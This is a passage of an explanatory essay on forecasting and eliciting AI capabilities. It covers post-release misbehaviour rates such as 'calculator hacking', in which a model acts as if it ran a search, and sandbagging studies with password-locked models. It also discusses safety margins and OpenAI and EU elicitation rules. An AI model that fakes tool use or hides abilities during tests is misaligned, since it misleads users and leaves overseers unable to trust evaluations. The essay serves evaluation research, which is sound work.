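Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved with users, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their simulation-based forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the other 9, where the smaller change made the old rate harder to beat.

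They had also registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat forecasts from the difficult prompts. It did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they don't count the result as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast.

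More traffic can't explain the difference, because a rate per 100,000 replies doesn't rise when users send more messages. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own users' conversations. Any difference from its original replies had to come from the test set-up, not from a change in what users were asking. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was generating the replies with different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this.

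This case is about misbehaviour, but the same reasoning would apply to a capability. Most forecasts from this method were within a factor of five, so a 21-fold miss was a good reason to look for a mistake. The same miss would have been unremarkable for the tail extrapolation, because its average error was a factor of 50.

The simulation's designers calculated in advance how common a new misbehaviour would have to be for them to detect it reliably. They had about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from after release and assumed that their audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new type of misbehaviour above that rate. For rarer behaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations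 that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that choice.

Outside evaluators can make less accurate forecasts with public data. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data.

### Why capabilities are harder to forecast

These methods can forecast what the public will find only if test and public attempts come from similar distributions. Jones and colleagues changed the number of queries but not their source, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new ways. Williams and colleagues measured a real change in what users asked and found that it added little error. But they compared successive versions of GPT-5 over a few months, and they warn that their results may not hold after a sudden change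 in what a model can do.

New abilities can change what people ask for. Users have little reason to keep giving a model tasks it always fails, so conversations with the old model may contain few attempts at something only the new one can do. Photo location might have been an exception, because early GPT-4 users were already asking where pictures had been taken. Replaying those conversations with o3 could have shown how much better it was at this. But the 2026 simulation left out conversations with file attachments, so it would probably have missed the improvement.

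A forecast also applies only to the method used in the tests behind it. No extrapolation from GPT-4 Turbo's first attempts at exploiting memory bugs could have shown how much better it would do with Project Naptime's tools. If evaluators forecast from poor prompts and users then do far better with good ones, the failed forecast is evidence of under-elicitation. But the forecast could also fail if the evaluators' prompts were reasonable and the working method was extremely rare. Results from the best prompt they tried may not indicate that a much better one exists, just as the 126 easy word problems gave little indication of the hard one.

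Most of the tests also involved behaviours that models can produce but normally avoid. If a model lacks a skill, there may be no measurable success rate to extrapolate. Kazdan and colleagues did forecast successes in mathematics and programming, but they used benchmark problems with known answers and predicted the share the model would solve, not the hardest problem it could solve. A forecast of peak capability would need evidence from tasks harder than any the evaluators had seen the model complete. If the model fails every attempt at those tasks, evaluators can still record partial progress, such as how many stages of a simulated attack it finishes, but they would then have to show that progress on the early stages predicts success on the last one.

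## Whether evaluators should be expected to match the public's search

If a replay test shows that users found a capability only because they made far more attempts, the evaluators did not under-elicit it. A critic can still object that the developer released the model believing it lacked an ability it had, and that the tests were meant to prevent this. The strength of that objection depends on what the evaluators set out to estimate.

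### Three things an evaluation might estimate

A company deciding whether to buy a model wants to know how often a typical attempt succeeds. Someone worried about petty criminals wants to know the chance of success within a fixed number of attempts, such as the 100 that one criminal can make. A developer deciding whether to release a model without safeguards needs to know the most that anyone will achieve with it.

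Suppose evaluators ask a model to write a working exploit for a payment terminal. They make 500 attempts, and all of them fail. The true success rate is 1 in 10,000, and users make 100,000 attempts after release.

| What the evaluators conclude | What is true |
|---|---|
| A typical attempt fails | It fails 99.99% of the time |
| A criminal with 100 attempts will probably fail | The criminal has a 1% chance of success |
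| Nobody will get an exploit from this model | There is a 99.995% chance that somebody will |

The evaluators ran the same test properly in each case. They make no significant error if they conclude that a typical attempt fails, but they make a serious one if they conclude that nobody will succeed. 500 failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.6%, and the public can expect ten successes even at a rate of 0.01%. The conclusion about the criminal is about as strong as the evidence allows, because a success rate below 0.6% gives at most about a 45% chance of success in 100 attempts.

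Safety policies are mainly concerned with the most anyone could get a model to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation", meaning that developers intend to test models without underestimating what they can do. Clymer, who wrote the Redwood Research post on terrorists and testing teams, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how dangerously a model will perform in a particular deployment. The critic has a point by that standard, since competent evaluators can still fail to produce the bound the developer needs.

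### The case for public scale

The developer starts the public's search by releasing the model. It knows that millions of people will try things with the model and earns money when they do, so it can hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have expected so many attempts.

The search also has to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt costs $2, and the public makes 100,000 attempts before somebody finds a prompt that works half the time. The search costs $200,000 in total, spread over many people, most of whom don't know they are taking part. Once somebody posts the prompt, anyone can use it for about $4 per success, including a criminal who could not have afforded the search.

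If the model's output is a working exploit, others can copy the code without using the model or knowing the method that produced it. An exploit that appears once in a million attempts may then be as dangerous as one that a prompt produces reliably.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the framework's first version, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that no small team, however skilled, can get as much out of a model as the internet will after release. He concluded that developers have to extrapolate beyond what their own testers can demonstrate, and should set their thresholds accordingly.

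That is a more modest demand than asking evaluators to match the search itself, which they usually can't afford.

Matching the public's number of attempts isn't a reasonable standard for evaluators, because they could meet it and still miss a capability that the public later finds. Suppose the evaluators make a million attempts before release, all of which fail, and the public then makes another million. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, which would give the public a 95% chance of at least one success. If failed attempts were their only evidence, the evaluators would need about 58 million of them, with no successes, to bring that chance down to 5% for one task and one method.

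### Outmatching the people who would do harm

Clymer argues that evaluators should be compared with the people who might misuse a model, not with the public as a whole. Evaluators stand in for those people when they try to get dangerous help from the model, so the test is good enough if they are at least as capable as the potential misusers, judged by labour and skill. By this standard, 100 full-time contractors can stand in for lone terrorists, but not for the whole open-source community.

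Most of that community doesn't want to build weapons. Its work helps lone terrorists when it publishes better ways to fine-tune or scaffold a model, but Clymer points out that evaluators can read the same publications. So evaluators can stay ahead of the terrorists without catching up with the community.

The public's success can mean different things for evaluators, depending on why the public succeeded. A prompt that works once in 100,000 attempts is of little use to terrorists, since a group that tried it 1,000 times would have about a 1% chance of success. Unless the group can copy the output itself, such a success hardly changes what evaluators should have concluded about terrorists. But if a user found a reliable method, the group can learn it in an afternoon, and the pre-release tests are out of date.

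Clymer proposes that a developer treat a deployment as a series of periods during which the methods people use stay roughly the same, run the evaluations again as methods improve, and respond if the model has become more dangerous in practice. If a developer repeats its tests every six months and new methods appear at random times, misusers will still have each method for three months on average before anyone tests the model with it. The developer could shorten this delay by watching for new methods and testing them as they appear.

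Repeating the tests helps only if the developer can still act on the result. Clymer acknowledges this by assuming that the model stays secure on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it), or someone steals them, other people can keep copies. The developer couldn't withdraw those copies or add safeguards to them, even if a later test revealed a serious danger.

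Evaluators of a model with public weights therefore have to allow, before release, for every method that people will invent while copies of the model remain in use. Forecasts from small tests can be far off even when the method stays fixed, and nobody can measure the success rate of a method that doesn't exist yet. For these models, the reply only slightly weakens the case for public scale.

The reply is also weaker against misusers who are better organized than lone terrorists. A state's hacking unit may have more people, money and time than the evaluators. No one can judge whether a testing team tried hard enough until the developer says which misusers it was supposed to outmatch.

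### Advantages that users lack

Evaluators who can't make as many attempts as the public can try to learn more from each one. Suppose a model's safeguards block 99% of the public's attempts at a dangerous task. If the evaluators use a version that never refuses, their 500 attempts are equivalent to 50,000 of the public's.

The greater the evaluators' advantages over users, the harder it is to attribute a later discovery to the number of attempts users made. If both groups succeed equally often per attempt, users must have made at least 58 times as many attempts as the evaluators for volume to explain the discovery comfortably. If evaluators succeed 100 times as often per attempt, users must have made about 5,800 times as many.

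Removing refusals doesn't help if ordinary prompts fail to reveal an ability the model has. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. Researchers deliberately hide abilities in models to find out which techniques recover them.

One way is to train a "password-locked" model, which answers correctly if the prompt contains a password and incorrectly otherwise. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes a "circuit-broken" version. Further training makes this model's internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing, which should make the ability harder to recover. Researchers can use the password to check what the model can do, then test whether a technique recovers that ability without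 it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to test whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared two models that hid an ability and three that instead had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three models with odd habits.

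In the next phase, the second team could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers written by a stronger model. Its score for identifying the sandbagging models rose only to two out of five. But training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which prompting had not done reliably.

The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on tasks where they weren't underperforming, the hidden abilities stayed hidden. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't reveal those abilities either. Clymer's account of fine-tuning suggests this is because training can correct underperformance only if the model also underperforms on the training examples.

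Earlier experiments had also favoured training on correct examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to unlock a model, even if they all came from a narrow subject area. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked too, though less reliably. Writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue needs no demonstrations or training, but it recovers only part of a hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*.

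These results suggest that evaluators who can fine-tune a model may not need to try as many prompts as the public does. A locked model could fail on thousands of ordinary prompts and then succeed after training on one good example. An evaluator with only the public version would have missed the ability because they couldn't fine-tune the model, however many prompts they tried.

But Taylor and colleagues warn that models researchers have locked on purpose may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. Their tests also used questions with clear right answers. And someone has to supply the correct example, which is impossible for a task nobody can do yet. Clymer adds that a model may do worse by imitating people than by using its own strategy.

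Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the contest, it sometimes raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing. An evaluator who sees a score rise may not know whether the training revealed an ability or taught one. The difference matters less if users can also fine-tune the model, because they can teach it the same thing.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

Even with these advantages, evaluators can report only what they got the model to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that tests give a lower bound, but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A lower bound is of little use to a developer that wants to leave out a safeguard, because the model may be more dangerous than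 the tests showed.

A lower bound is still useful if the evaluators publish the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one test set-up unless the researchers explain how they elicited those abilities. Their search found 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on, and 18% of full-text papers gave the date of the test. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details.

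They studied academic papers, not developers' safety tests, but anyone judging a later discovery needs the same details. Suppose evaluators report 500 failed attempts at 40 cents each, with no refusals and no web access. If a user then succeeds by giving the model web access, readers can see the difference and ask whether the evaluators should have allowed it too. If the evaluators had reported only that the model "cannot do this", outsiders could not tell whether they had tried five times or 500.

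A developer still has to decide what to do, which requires a safety margin, or buffer. AI Lab Watch describes this as a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would add to the results. Suppose the threshold on a test is 60% and a new model scores 45%. If newer methods raised earlier models' scores by 5 to 20 points in the year after release, a cautious developer would add 20 points, get 65%, and treat the model as over the threshold.

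The margin needs to be larger if the elicitation was poor. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites a comparison in which the same model scored from about 20% to 80% on an 89-task benchmark, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. Evaluators who used the worst harness would have needed a margin of about 60 points just to allow for tools that already existed. Those who used the best would have needed a margin only for future improvements.

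A developer that adds a 20-point margin to every score will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and its safeguards may then block biologists and security staff with legitimate requests. No margin short of the whole scale can guarantee that the public won't exceed it, so the developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm a missed ability could do.

OpenAI takes precautions when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, which provides a safety margin without specifying its size. The company announced its uncertainty about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, less than four weeks before release. The model did turn out to reach the Critical level, so waiting for proof would have been a mistake.

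AI Lab Watch complained that the 2025 framework didn't mention a safety buffer. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, does include "appropriate safety margins" and gives the cannot-rule-out practice as an example. It doesn't specify the size of these margins, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI left enough room for what users might find.

### What developers and the EU require

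The standard in OpenAI's 2025 framework is close to Clymer's. Evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in the company's threat model could extract from the AI model. OpenAI says it will test with the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds then available. It says it will adjust its effort to the access people will have, which could mean, for example, fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. It also plans to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

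A written standard doesn't guarantee that a company will make the effort. OpenAI promised in its previous framework to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, and AI Lab Watch says the company ignored that promise.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They can also show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

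Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the appendix that contains the code's elicitation requirement. Developers must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that minimize under-elicitation. They must match their effort to the abilities of potential misusers and to the way they expect people to use the model. Examples of elicitation include adjusting computing power, tools, scaffolding, prompts and fine-tuning.

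This is mostly a standard for the quality of the methods. The part about misusers fits Clymer's reply, since it doesn't require evaluators to match everyone. The part about expected use is less clear, because a developer that expects a billion users arguably expects an enormous number of attempts. A regulator could read the requirement as obliging the developer to allow for those attempts, through a forecast or a margin if not through more testing.

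The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, and to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering the risks acceptable would no longer hold. If a model passed its tests with the best public harness, the release of a much better one would be an obvious example of such a condition.

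The code provides for independent evaluators to continue the search alongside users after release. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed, its developer must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can use methods that didn't exist at the time of the original tests and, unlike ordinary users, can try them on the version with the fewest safeguards. The code also suggests bug bounties and monitoring public forums, which could alert the developer to new methods sooner.

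Finally, the code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". It gives no figure, but a developer could sensibly base one on past errors, whether or not anybody was at fault for them. Suppose users exceeded a developer's test results by 15 points on each of its last three models. The evaluators might be excused each time because users made far more attempts, but the developer would have no such excuse if it left a margin of only five points for the fourth model.
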